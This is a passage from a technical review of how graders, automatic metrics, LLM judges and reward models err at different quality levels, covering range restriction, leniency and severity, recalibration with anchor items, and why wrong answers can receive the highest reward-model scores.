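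With three reviewers, normal distributions and equal errors, this procedure should give zero for any group smaller than about the best 55% or the worst 55%. The actual figures, 69% and 45%, differ in the direction Erosheva and colleagues describe. But good proposals may be closer together in quality than bad ones, and reviewers used the best score much more readily than the worst. Erosheva and colleagues add that reviewers may concentrate on weeding out weak proposals, and might make finer distinctions among strong ones if asked.

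Reviewers can also give good proposals very similar scores without agreeing on their order. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of European research grants, found very high agreement between reviewers and linked it partly to the generally high quality of the proposals.

### The dispute over summarization metrics

Developers of summarization systems often score summaries with automatic metrics, such as the number of words a summary shares with a human-written one. In *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, Peyrard (2019) found that metrics that agree on average-scoring summaries disagree strongly on high-scoring ones. Researchers had tested the metrics on output from older systems, but newer systems mostly produced high-scoring summaries. Peyrard called for human ratings of these summaries, because disagreement between metrics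 doesn't show which one to trust.

In *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) suspected range restriction. They compared six metrics on documents from two collections, TAC and CNN/DailyMail, using hundreds of summaries per document. They generated most of the summaries with a search algorithm to cover the range from bad to good. They then averaged each summary's scores across the metrics and divided each document's range of averages into three bands of equal width.

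They measured agreement between two metrics with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of items that the metrics put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The table averages their published figures over all 15 pairs of metrics.

| Summaries compared | TAC | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Full range | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Top two thirds of the range | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Top third | 0.40 | 0.37 |
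| Middle third | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Bottom third | 0.28 | 0.39 |

The first three rows repeat Peyrard's comparison and show the same decline in agreement towards the top. The decline disappears in the last three rows, which compare bands of equal width. On TAC, the metrics agree most in the top band. On CNN/DailyMail, they agree least there, but only slightly less than in the bottom band.

For each summary, Peyrard also counted how many others every metric ranked above it and how many at least one metric ranked above it. The ratio of the first count to the second falls as summaries improve, which looks like growing disagreement among the metrics. Bhandari and colleagues found the same trend when they replaced the real scores with random numbers.

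Peyrard's practical warning still holds despite this criticism. Among high-scoring summaries, the choice of metric strongly affects which one ranks first, and a developer needs human ratings to know which metric is right. But the criticism does refute the claim that good summaries are especially hard to score. Bhandari and colleagues haven't shown that the metrics are equally accurate at every level either, since two metrics can agree and both be wrong. They also sorted items by the scores they were comparing, as Erosheva and colleagues did, which lowers agreement within every band.

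The opposite mistake is to conclude that a metric works well after testing it on a set that includes a few terrible items. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) found in *Tangled up in BLEU* that such outliers often make researchers overconfident in machine translation metrics. One very bad system widens the range, and almost any metric can rank it last.

### Metrics on nearly perfect translations

Translation is a better test than summarization because professional linguists have marked the errors in many machine translations. A flawless translation scores 0, each minor error subtracts 1 point, and each major error subtracts 5. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas et al., 2024) compared these scores with those of automatic metrics. The table gives rank correlations for four of the metrics on English-to-German translations.

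| Metric | All translations together | Translations of the same text | High-quality translations of the same text |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| xCOMET-XL | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| MaTESe | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

The first column shows how well a metric separates good translations from bad ones across many different texts. The other two columns measure the ability a developer needs when generating several translations of one sentence and keeping the best. High-quality translations here are those that score above −5, so they have no major errors. Agrawal and colleagues found that every metric they tested did worse on these translations, and they suggest that this may be because the human scores fall in a narrow range and are often tied.

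The range-restriction formula allows a rough check of whether the narrower range explains the whole drop. If it did, every metric's drop would imply the same value of $k$, because all the metrics scored the same translations and were compared with the same human scores. The drop from the second column to the third implies a $k$ of about 0.40 for COMET, 0.50 for xCOMET-XL, 0.72 for MaTESe and 0.76 for GEMBA-MQM. These estimates are approximate because the formula is for ordinary correlations rather than averaged rank correlations, but they differ widely, so something besides the narrower range affects some metrics more than others.

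Ties probably explain part of the drop in correlation among the best translations. MaTESe and GEMBA-MQM score translations by finding individual errors, so they can easily give two flawless translations the same score. Most other metrics produce continuous scores and will rank one flawless translation above the other, which lowers their correlation with tied human scores.

Agrawal and colleagues also ran a test that range restriction can't affect. They took only the translations in which linguists had found no errors and checked whether each metric gave them a top score, at least 0.99 on a common scale. Nine of the 15 metrics never gave one. This is a clear error at the top of the range, but it could be a consistent shift, which recalibration would remove without changing the ranking.

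GEMBA-MQM, which uses the language model GPT-4, was the best of the metrics at detecting flawless translations, but it had a more serious problem. It often gave GPT-4's own translations the top score even when linguists had marked errors in them. Recalibrating all the scores with one curve can't correct this, because those translations get the same score as flawless ones from other systems.

In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, the organizers of a leading annual translation competition warn that their metric-based ranking may favor systems that generate several translations and use metrics to choose among them (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025). They planned to replace it with a ranking by human evaluators.

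### How to test whether errors grow at the top

A direct test measures the size of graders' errors at each level of quality. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) calculated how many points each score in 134,991 Norwegian grant reviews lay from the average for the same application. They chose this measure partly because reliability can fall when applications are alike, even if reviewers disagree no more than usual. Comparing this distance for weak, average and strong applications would show whether disagreement grows with quality, though it would miss errors that all the reviewers share. Dressage judges do show larger errors at the top by this measure, because their marks spread out more as performances rise above average.

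Researchers should sort the items by ratings that play no other part in the test, because sorting by the scores under study reduced agreement in the grant and summarization studies. They also can't settle the question by using the range-restriction formula in reverse to estimate the correlation over the full range, because that calculation assumes errors are equally large across the range, which is the point in dispute.

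How well a grader ranks work depends on the size of its errors and on how much its scores bunch together. A second test therefore compares pairs of items with the same gap in quality at the bottom, middle and top of the range. The grader in the earlier example correctly ranks two essays 6 points apart about 68% of the time, but only about 59% of the time if bunching halves the gap between their average scores. Tests of reward models on pairs of good answers also need to match the gap in quality, because good answers are often close together.

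Comparing pairs with a 6-point gap works only if that gap means the same thing throughout the range, which is doubtful on a scale with a fixed maximum. Researchers could instead choose pairs for which the same share of people, say 75%, prefer the better item, and confirm that share with a second group of people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 68% to 59%, they would need about 460 independent pairs at each level, and excellent work is often too rare to provide that many.

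## AI judges that score everything too high or too low

An AI judge can also be too lenient or too severe at every level of quality. If the scale had no ends, the error would be the same everywhere, and shifting every score by the same amount would remove it. But a judge can't score past the ends of a bounded scale, so the error shrinks near the top if the judge is lenient and near the bottom if it is severe.

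Suppose 100 essays each deserve a whole mark from 1 to 5. One judge gives each essay one mark more than it deserves, up to a maximum of 5, and another gives each one mark less, down to a minimum of 1.

| Mark deserved | Essays | Lenient judge gives | Error | Severe judge gives | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 3 | +1 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 40 | 4 | +1 | 2 | −1 |
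| 4 | 20 | 5 | +1 | 3 | −1 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 4 | −1 |

When a researcher sorts the essays by the mark they deserve, the lenient judge looks perfect on the excellent ones and wrong on all the others. But only 10 of the 30 essays it gave a 5 deserve that mark. The severe judge is wrong about every excellent essay, yet the essays it gave a 4 are exactly the ten best. At the bottom of the range, it gave 30 essays the same mark of 1. Both judges have a mean absolute error of 0.9 marks, but only the severe one can pick out the best work. A judge that added two marks would give a 5 to 70 of the 100 essays.

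### Judges that crowd the top

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models score a preferred and a rejected chatbot response to each of 5,000 prompts. The models saw one response at a time, with no reference answer. Two of the larger ones, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene-1, gave even the rejected responses average scores between 7 and 8 out of 10.

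The scores also varied with the random seed, a number that fixes the chance choices a model makes as it generates text. Each judge scored every response with ten seeds. A single score matched the judge's most frequent score for that response 70% to 80% of the time for the most consistent judges, and 40% to 50% of the time for the least consistent.

Scores crowded into a narrow range produce ties. The table shows how often three of the judges ordered a pair the same way as GPT-4, whose preferences served as the reference. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

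| Judge | Scale | Same order as GPT-4 | Tie | Opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–5 | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% |
| | 1–10 | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

A ten-point scale leaves fewer ties than a five-point one, but that helps only if the judge can tell the responses apart. With Llama as the judge, the share of ties fell by 15.4 percentage points, and 11.1 of those points became correct rankings. With InternLM, the share fell by 35.2 percentage points, but these split almost evenly between correct and incorrect rankings, as they would if the judge were guessing at random.

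High scores alone don't prove leniency. Girrbach and colleagues had no human scores for these responses, and a rejected response may still be good. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini gave full marks on a scale from 0 to 5 in 78.9% of 2,284 evaluations of its own answers, but many of those answers were correct solutions to math and science problems, so the high marks may also have been deserved. Differences between judges scoring the same work are stronger evidence. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), judges from the Qwen3 family gave solutions to research-level math problems scores close to 10 out of 10, while OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models spread their scores for the same solutions across the range.

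### Reading finer scores from inside the model

A language model generates text by giving every possible next word or number a probability and then choosing one. A judge's single whole-number score hides most of this information. Girrbach and colleagues recovered it by weighting each possible score $k$ by its probability $p(k)$:

$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,p(k)$$

Suppose a judge gives one response a 70% chance of an 8 and a 30% chance of a 9, and gives a slightly better response a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9. Their probability-weighted average scores are 8.3 and 8.4, so the better response always ranks first. If the judge instead draws one score for each response from these probabilities, the two tie 54% of the time and the worse response wins 18% of the time.

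Girrbach and colleagues tried two other methods. In one, they asked the judge whether a response was good and used the probability it gave to "yes" as the score. In the other, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the numbers the model computes internally as it reads the response (its activations).

Weighted scores improved most judges' rankings. Average accuracy on ten sets of response pairs rose from 76% to 80% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 78% to 82% for Selene-1. The researchers then had the judges score 22 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and compared their rankings with GPT-5-mini's. The rank correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.45 for Llama and from 0.40 to 0.48 for Selene-1.

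The method failed for Qwen3 14B, lowering its pairwise accuracy from 74% to 64% and its rank correlation from 0.40 to −0.15. A probe on the same model reached 78% and 0.46, so the model contained useful information that its score probabilities didn't reflect. The probability of "yes" worked well for comparing pairs, but it was usually close to 0 or 1 and matched graded reference scores less closely.

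A weighted score is roughly the average a judge would give over a very large number of calls. It removes the randomness of a single call but keeps any leniency that all the calls share. On a five-point scale, weighted scores correlated with reference scores about as well as ordinary scores did (0.60 weighted and 0.61 ordinary for Llama, 0.64 and 0.63 for Selene-1). Weighting helped mainly by ordering responses that would otherwise have tied.

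### Judges that mark learners' essays too low

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found the opposite lean on 258 essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12. Two trained raters had scored each essay from 1 to 5 on six traits, such as grammar and vocabulary. The five judges were three language models and Jev, which was queried in two ways and counted as two judges. Jev returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text.

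When the judges disagreed with the human score, they scored lower 96.9% to 99.5% of the time, depending on the judge. On average, they scored below the human score by 0.77 levels (Gemini 3.8 Flash) to 1.28 levels (GPT-5.6 Luna). They gave the exact human score 13% to 30% of the time, while two human raters matched each other 51.4% of the time. Rounding accounts for 0.23 levels of the average difference, because nearly half of the human scores were averages halfway between two levels and Rao and Callison-Burch rounded them up. Against the unrounded averages, the judges were still 0.54 to 1.04 levels too low.

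Severe scoring produced ties at the bottom of the scale, as in the five-point example. Luna rated 192 of the 258 essays level 1 for grammar, a level the human raters used only once in 516 grammar ratings.

Adding one level to every score was the best constant correction for all five judges. It raised exact agreement to between 46.8% and 59.6%, close to or above the agreement between human raters. But quadratic weighted kappa, which also counts the size of the errors, reached only 0.31 to 0.48, compared with 0.50 between the raters. The judges also compressed the scale towards the middle, which a constant can't correct. For each one-level increase in the human score, a judge's score rose by only 0.29 to 0.44 levels on average. Jev, for example, scored the weakest group of essays about 1.0 level too low and the strongest group 1.6 levels too low.

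Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters learned conventions that the written rubric leaves out. The rubric's grammar levels differ only in words like "many" and "some", and a rater trained on learners' essays knows how many errors are normal for this group. The AI judges had only the rubric's text, which describes level 5 as native-like. Their scores came closest to the raters' on cohesion, where the rubric lists identifiable features such as transitional words.

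One result counts against this explanation. Perplexity's Decider, a model of the same type as Jev, used the same rubric with no sample essays. It matched the human score 47.1% or 51.0% of the time, depending on the form of the question, and needed no correction. Perplexity has disclosed nothing about Decider's training that explains the difference.

### Similar rankings, different severity

Correlation can't measure how severe a judge is. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) ran a pre-registered audit to measure how much correlation misses, fixing the hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. Twelve models scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English-language essays from ASAP, a public collection released in 2012.

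On the Brazilian essays, every judge's scores had a correlation of between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human scores, but the most lenient and most severe judges were 219 points apart on average. The table shows four of the twelve judges. Typical error is the root-mean-square error, and the last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Judge | Average offset | Correlation | Typical error | Typical error without the offset |
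|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 | 181 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 165 | 160 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 | 158 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 | 153 |

Sonnet 4.6 has the largest uncorrected error of all twelve judges, but the smallest error of these four once we remove its offset. Someone who chose a judge by uncorrected error would reject the one that a simple correction helps most.

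The human scores for the Brazilian essays came from websites that don't document their raters, so the zero point of these offsets is uncertain. That uncertainty doesn't affect the 219-point gap between judges. The ASAP essays allow a better comparison with people because two trained raters scored each one. The two raters' average scores differed by about 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges will naturally span a wider range than two people, but the judges' standard deviation was also 8 to 15 times the one implied by the gap between the human raters.

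Severity also changed between versions of the same model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and in every pair the two differed in severity by more than chance would explain. Claude Sonnet became 45 points more lenient from version 4 to 4.5 and 133 points more severe from 4.5 to 4.6. If a school switched from 4.5 to 4.6, its students' average would fall by 133 points even if they wrote as well as before.

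Calling the judges repeatedly did little to reduce these errors. Nine of the judges gave largely reproducible scores with one call, and the other three needed two. If Sonnet 4.6 varies between calls as much as the average judge, its typical error would be about 246 points with one call and 242 with an unlimited number.

Judges that compare two responses can also be consistent but wrong. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity*. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, nearly always repeated their own verdicts but clearly favored answers in one position. With each pair shown in both orders, the first response should win about 50% of the time, but Qwen 3 8B's rate was 19 percentage points away from that.

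### What recalibration repairs

The simplest way to correct a judge's severity is to have it score some items that people have already scored, called anchor items, and add the average gap between the human scores and its own to all its later scores. Sunkavalli tested this on Brazilian essays outside the anchor set. Averaged over the judges, the typical error fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100.

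A short calculation explains why more anchors soon stop helping. Let $\sigma$ be the error that would remain if we knew the offset exactly. An offset estimated from $n$ essays is itself wrong by about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so the total error is

$$\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}} = \sigma\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}}$$

With $\sigma = 159$ this gives 167, 162 and 160, the same as the measured values. Thirty anchors are enough to estimate the offset, and the remaining error comes from disagreement about individual essays.

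Fitting a straight line, which also adjusts how widely the scores spread, reduced the error to 154 points. The published figures imply that the human scores had a standard deviation of about 180, so a judge that gave every essay the average human score would have an error of about 180 points. For a judge whose correlation with the human scores is $r$, no straight line can reduce the error below $180\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which is 154 points when $r$ is 0.52. Only a judge that orders the essays more as people do could have a lower error. Some of the remaining error comes from the human scores, which are not perfectly reliable.

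A more flexible method, which adjusts the judge's scores so that each part of the scale is used as often as human raters use it, did worse, with an error of 178 points. Sunkavalli attributes this to overfitting, meaning that the curve was fitted to chance features of the 100 anchor essays. But two sets of scores with the same average and spread and a correlation of 0.52 differ by about $180\sqrt{2(1-0.52)} = 176$ points, so the method would have done almost as badly with unlimited anchors. Restoring realistic numbers of very high and very low scores makes the individual scores less accurate.

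Recalibration matters most for pass marks. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on their human score but failed on the score from Amazon's Nova Lite. A correction based on 100 anchors cut that share to 10% but raised the share wrongly passed from 1% to 16%, so the judge still misclassified about a quarter of all essays. Adding a constant to every score is equivalent to lowering the pass mark by that amount, so more essays pass but their ranking stays the same.

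A single offset also fails when a judge's severity varies with quality. Sunkavalli checked this on the ASAP essays, grouping them by one rater's score and comparing the judges with the other rater to rule out regression to the mean. The judges were harsher on better essays in two of the four essay sets. One set showed no such trend, and in a set of long narratives the judges were harsher on weaker essays. A curve that rises at varying rates can correct each of these patterns, but each set needs its own curve.

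No conversion can separate outputs that have the same score. In the five-point example, the lenient judge gave 30 essays a 5, but 20 of them deserve a 4 and 10 deserve a 5. The best conversion turns each 5 into 4.33, which corrects the average but leaves the 30 essays tied. Nor can any conversion rank the 192 essays that Luna gave the lowest grammar level. Ranking tied essays requires new information, such as the probabilities behind each score or a second judge's scores.

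### Why the errors fall in different places

Whether a judge scores too high or too low, and by how much, depends on the dataset as well as the model. Llama 3.3 70B was the only lenient judge on the Brazilian essays, but on the ASAP essays it scored below the human raters by an average of 19% of the scale. Rao and Callison-Burch used the same description of an engaging reply for two collections of chat dialogues, but Jev and the three language models scored 0.73 to 1.03 levels too low on the first and at most 0.31 levels too low on the second. The human raters had given the top level to 59% of replies in the first collection and 35% in the second, perhaps because they judged each reply against others in the same collection.

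The scoring scale also affects how high or low a judge scores. Kim and colleagues changed only the scale and found that GPT-5-mini favored certain numbers. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave a 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, which converts to 80 out of 100, although its usual score on the 0-to-5 scale was full marks. When it was told to give the maximum to any fully correct or excellent answer, the share of scores more than 10 points away from the 0-to-5 result fell from 64.8% to 3.2% on one set of math problems, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on open-ended requests. A 6.2-to-7.2 scale is unusual, but Li and colleagues found that agreement with human scores also varied between the ordinary ranges of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. An offset measured on one scale may therefore be wrong for another.

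Some AI judges score only slightly too high or too low on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten recent models rate the sentiment or toxicity of sentences. On a scale from 1 to 7, the models' averages differed from the human averages by only 0.11 points. These tasks are simpler than grading essays, and each model still had its own tendency to score too high or too low.

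The same models also checked answers to difficult exam questions against the correct answers, with an accuracy of 92.7% to 98.3%. Vaugrante and Hagendorff looked separately at 124 answers on which nearly all the judges agreed, and treated the majority verdict as correct. On these, GPT-5.5 erred only by rejecting correct answers, and Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong ones. Another Gemini model had written the answers, which may have made Gemini 3.7 Flash more generous. Across the full set of answers, accepting wrong answers accounted for 81.3% of the judges' errors with a brief prompt and 52.4% with a detailed one.

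Anyone who relies on a judge's scores therefore has to measure how far it scores too high or too low on their own material and instructions, and again when the model changes. Sunkavalli found that having the old and new versions score the same 20 essays would detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, would take about 100 essays.

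## Where reward models make their errors

A reward model's scale comes entirely from the pairs of responses in its training data, not from a rubric that defines each score. Its errors therefore depend heavily on which pairs it was trained on and how hard they were to tell apart.

### How training moves the scores

Let $r_w$ be the score of the preferred response, $r_l$ the score of the rejected one, and $d=r_w-r_l$ the gap between them. Training tries to minimize a loss that grows as $\sigma(d)$, the Bradley–Terry probability of the choice that the person made, falls:

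$$L = -\ln \sigma(d), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_w} = -\big(1-\sigma(d)\big), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_l} = 1-\sigma(d)$$

The two slopes are equal and opposite, so each training step pushes the preferred response's score up and the rejected one's down equally hard. The strength of the push equals the probability the model gave to the wrong choice, which is 0.05 if the preferred response is already 3 points ahead, 0.5 if the scores are level and 0.95 if it is 3 points behind. The push is therefore strongest for pairs the model scores in the wrong order. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as a form of concentration on hard examples, but incorrectly says that pairs with similar scores get the largest adjustments.

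If many people judge the same pair and a share $p$ of them prefer the first response, the average loss is lowest when the first response scores $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ higher than the second. This gap is 0.41 if 60% prefer the first response and 2.2 if 90% do. If everyone prefers it, a larger gap always lowers the loss, so training keeps pushing the scores apart.

Both responses in each training pair answer the same prompt, so the loss doesn't fix the scores for one prompt relative to those for another. A poem that scores 7 may be no better than tax advice that scores 4. Researchers who want to examine the top of a reward model's range therefore have to rank responses to the same prompt.

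### Why close pairs are hardest

When two responses are close in quality, people disagree about which is better. If they split 60 to 40, 40% of the training labels for such pairs favor the response most people consider worse, and even a perfect reward model would agree with only 60% of the test labels for them. The correct gap between the two scores is also small. If the model's error in that gap has a standard deviation of 1, the model will reverse the order of a 60–40 pair 34% of the time, but of a 90–10 pair only 1.4% of the time.

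Reward models that judge speech quality err most often when two clips have similar ratings. In *From Scores to Preferences*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took six collections of clips that listeners had rated for quality and used the average ratings to form pairs with a better and a worse clip. Their best reward model, trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, ranked 80.0% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 75.8% for the same kind of model trained to predict the ratings directly. On the pairs with the closest average ratings, even the best model was wrong at least 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Errors became much less common as the difference in ratings grew.

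Some of those errors are probably errors in the listeners' ratings, not the model's. If eight people rate each clip and their votes have a variance of 1, the difference between two clips' averages has a standard error of 0.5. When the averages differ by 0.2 and we know nothing else about the clips, the one with the lower average is actually better about a third of the time, so a perfect model would appear wrong on about a third of such pairs.

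Cao and colleagues tried to improve accuracy on close pairs by using a different type of model, which writes a comparison before scoring, and giving it a larger reward for getting those pairs right. On pairs whose scores were within half a point of each other, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 60.7% in one collection and from 57.2% to 58.9% in another. We would expect gains this small if many of the labels were unreliable, although the pairs may also just be hard.

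Two responses can also look alike to the model when one is clearly better. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, give the example of a correct program and a nearly identical one with a logical error that makes it useless. A typical reward model converts each response into a list of numbers, $h$, and computes the score as a weighted sum of them. The adjustment to those weights after one pair has the size

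$$\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\,\lVert h_w-h_l\rVert$$

where the second factor is the distance between the two lists. If the lists are nearly the same, the push up and the push down almost cancel, and the model learns little even when it has the pair in the wrong order. A refusal and a compliant answer to a dangerous request are far apart, so they produce a large adjustment even when the model's error is no larger.

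On RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, Xie and colleagues found the smallest distances and the weakest adjustments in the reasoning category. They then reduced the effect of distance by giving similar-looking pairs more weight in training, which improved reasoning results by more than 5%. They tested this only on small models, with two to three billion parameters, but the improvement suggests that some errors on close pairs come from the training method and are avoidable.

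### Few excellent responses to learn from

Close pairs can occur anywhere in the range, but excellent responses are also hard to compare because most training sets contain few of them. If 5% of a model's responses are excellent and developers draw pairs at random, a set of 80,000 pairs, the size that Xie and colleagues used, will contain about 7,600 pairs with one excellent response and one ordinary one, but only about 200 with two excellent ones. The reward model therefore gets many examples of excellent responses beating ordinary ones, but very few that show which of two excellent responses is better.

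In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained reward models on crowdworkers' choices between two chatbot replies. They checked whether crowdworkers preferred a reply that scored $d$ points higher as often as the formula $\sigma(d)$ predicts. Models trained only on helpfulness matched the prediction very closely. Those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness were right slightly more often than their scores implied.

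Bai and colleagues found that reward models were less accurate on pairs in which both replies scored above a threshold, and that accuracy fell further as they raised the threshold. They suggested that sophisticated replies may be harder to tell apart, that the training data held few very good replies, and that two high-scoring replies usually have similar scores (range restriction).

The calibration formula can help separate these causes. A reply that leads by 1 point should win 73% of the time, whether the two scores are high or low. If it wins less often among high-scoring pairs, the model is worse there for some reason other than similar scores. The threshold test can't separate the causes because it mixes pairs with different leads.

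Bai and colleagues therefore expected diminishing returns from training a chatbot towards ever higher scores. They also saw a reason to keep collecting new comparisons of replies from the improved chatbot. They did this roughly every week, which added more high-quality replies to the data.

The reward model was also confidently wrong on a few pairs. In each, one reply admitted ignorance and the other was thorough and well written but misleading, and the model scored the misleading one much higher. People wrote the worst example by hand, while the training data contained only replies by AI models, so unfamiliar text may explain that error better than high quality does.

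*Chasing the Tail* (2025) provides more direct evidence that missing examples matter. It tested scoring against written rubrics instead of a trained reward model. On 1,000 prompts, the rubric scores agreed with a reference judge 66.2% of the time in the low-scoring region and 40.3% in the high-scoring one. The high-scoring answers may have been closer in quality, so that difference alone proves little. But improving the rubrics with four pairs of excellent answers raised agreement by 8.9 percentage points in the high region and 2.7 in the low one. Using one pair of good answers instead raised it by less than 2 points in each region.

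### Different scores for equally good answers

Most tests of reward models assume that one answer in each pair is better. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discretizing Reward Models* that this assumption hides a common error: giving equally good answers very different scores. One of their prompts asks for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Hsieh Su-wei and Barbora Strýcová won the women's doubles together, yet the reward model Skywork V1 gave −8.2 to one name and −1.7 to the other. Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, got −19.3, lower than the −18.8 for Jack Sock, who won nothing that year.

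Viswanathan and colleagues measured this on questions from RewardBench 2 that have several correct answers. They counted two scores as equal if the gap between them was at most about a tenth of the spread of scores for that question.

| Reward model | Correct answer scored above a wrong one | Equally good answers scored alike |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% |
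| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% |

The last column also includes pairs of wrong answers, which the test treats as equally bad. Some wrong answers are surely worse than others, so a difference between their scores isn't always an error.

These score differences are spread, and an ordinary accuracy test can miss them completely. If the random part of every score is less than half the distance between adjacent quality levels, the model will rank every better answer above every worse one and still give different scores to equally good answers. That is harmless to someone who wants only one good answer, because any answer from the top level will do. Spread causes harm when it is larger than the distance between levels, as it was for Farah and Sock.

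### How wrong answers reach the top

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) examines how much scores vary among correct and wrong answers. It uses 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a model that tried to solve it. The problems cover school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and competitive programming, and each answer is known to be correct or wrong. Yano and colleagues scored the answers with six reward models chosen from the top of the RewardBench 2 rankings. The table shows the results for competition mathematics problems answered by Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

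| Reward model | Mean score, correct | Mean score, wrong | Variance, correct | Variance, wrong | Skewness, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMO (Llama 8B) | −2.1 | −3.2 | 2.0 | 4.3 | −1.3 |
| RM-RB2 (Llama 8B) | −0.07 | −1.0 | 0.87 | 1.8 | −0.89 |
| Skywork V2 (Llama 8B) | 18 | 11 | 53 | 74 | 0.41 |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen 1.7B) | 6.1 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 8.1 | −0.80 |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen 4B) | 17 | 11 | 35 | 22 | 0.39 |
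| Skywork V2 (Qwen 8B) | 8.3 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 12 | −0.89 |

All six models gave correct answers higher scores on average, and for five of them the scores of wrong answers varied more. Yano and colleagues report the same statistics for two other combinations of problem set and answering model, which makes 18 comparisons in total. Correct answers had the higher mean in all 18, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. When problems are examined one by one, both patterns held in 71% of cases. The scores of wrong answers probably vary more because an answer can be wrong in many ways, from gibberish to a careful solution with one slip near the end.

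Wrong answers can get the very highest scores because their scores are more spread out. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for wrong answers. The last column below assumes equal numbers of correct and wrong answers.

| Score above | Share of correct answers | Share of wrong answers | Correct among answers above this score |
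|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 66% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 15.9% | 76% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 50% |
| 6 | 0.003% | 0.13% | 2% |

The chance that an answer is correct rises with its score up to a point, then falls. A score of 6 is four standard deviations above the mean for correct answers but only three above the mean for wrong ones, so nearly all the answers that reach it are wrong. This reward model still ranks a correct answer above a wrong one 81% of the time, about as often as the best speech model, so the problem can't be detected from its pairwise accuracy.

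In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a reward model scored one such answer above 99.8% of the responses in the experiment. The answer was long and worked through several steps of mathematics, but it reached the wrong result and ignored the required format.

Variance alone overstates the danger, however, because it counts unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones. In 12 of the 18 comparisons in the table on mathematics problems, skewness was negative, which means that the scores of wrong answers stretched further down than up. In those cases, much of the extra variance probably comes from terrible answers that the reward model correctly scored very low, and a normal distribution with the same variance would predict too many wrong answers at the top. With four of the reward models, the highest-scored of 8,192 answers was correct more often than the highest-scored of 32, averaged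 over all problems.

### An audit of thirteen reward models

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, looked directly at the high-scoring answers. They used a public collection with about 500 prompts for each of five tasks: competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, a broad knowledge test, following precise instructions, and writing short Python programs. Each prompt had 32 answers, and 13 reward models had scored every answer. For each of the 65 combinations of task and reward model, they compared the share of correct answers among the four highest-scored with the share among all 32.

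In 59 of the 65 cases, the top eighth was no worse than the average answer. All six exceptions were on the Python task, MBPP+. The last column of the table shows the loss from always taking the highest-scored of the 32 programs. For Eurus and Skywork, this loss is measured against taking the higher-scored of two programs. For the other four, it is measured against taking a program at random, because no amount of selection by score did better than that.

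| Reward model | Pairs in the right order | Top four compared with all 32 (percentage points) | Loss from taking the top program (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
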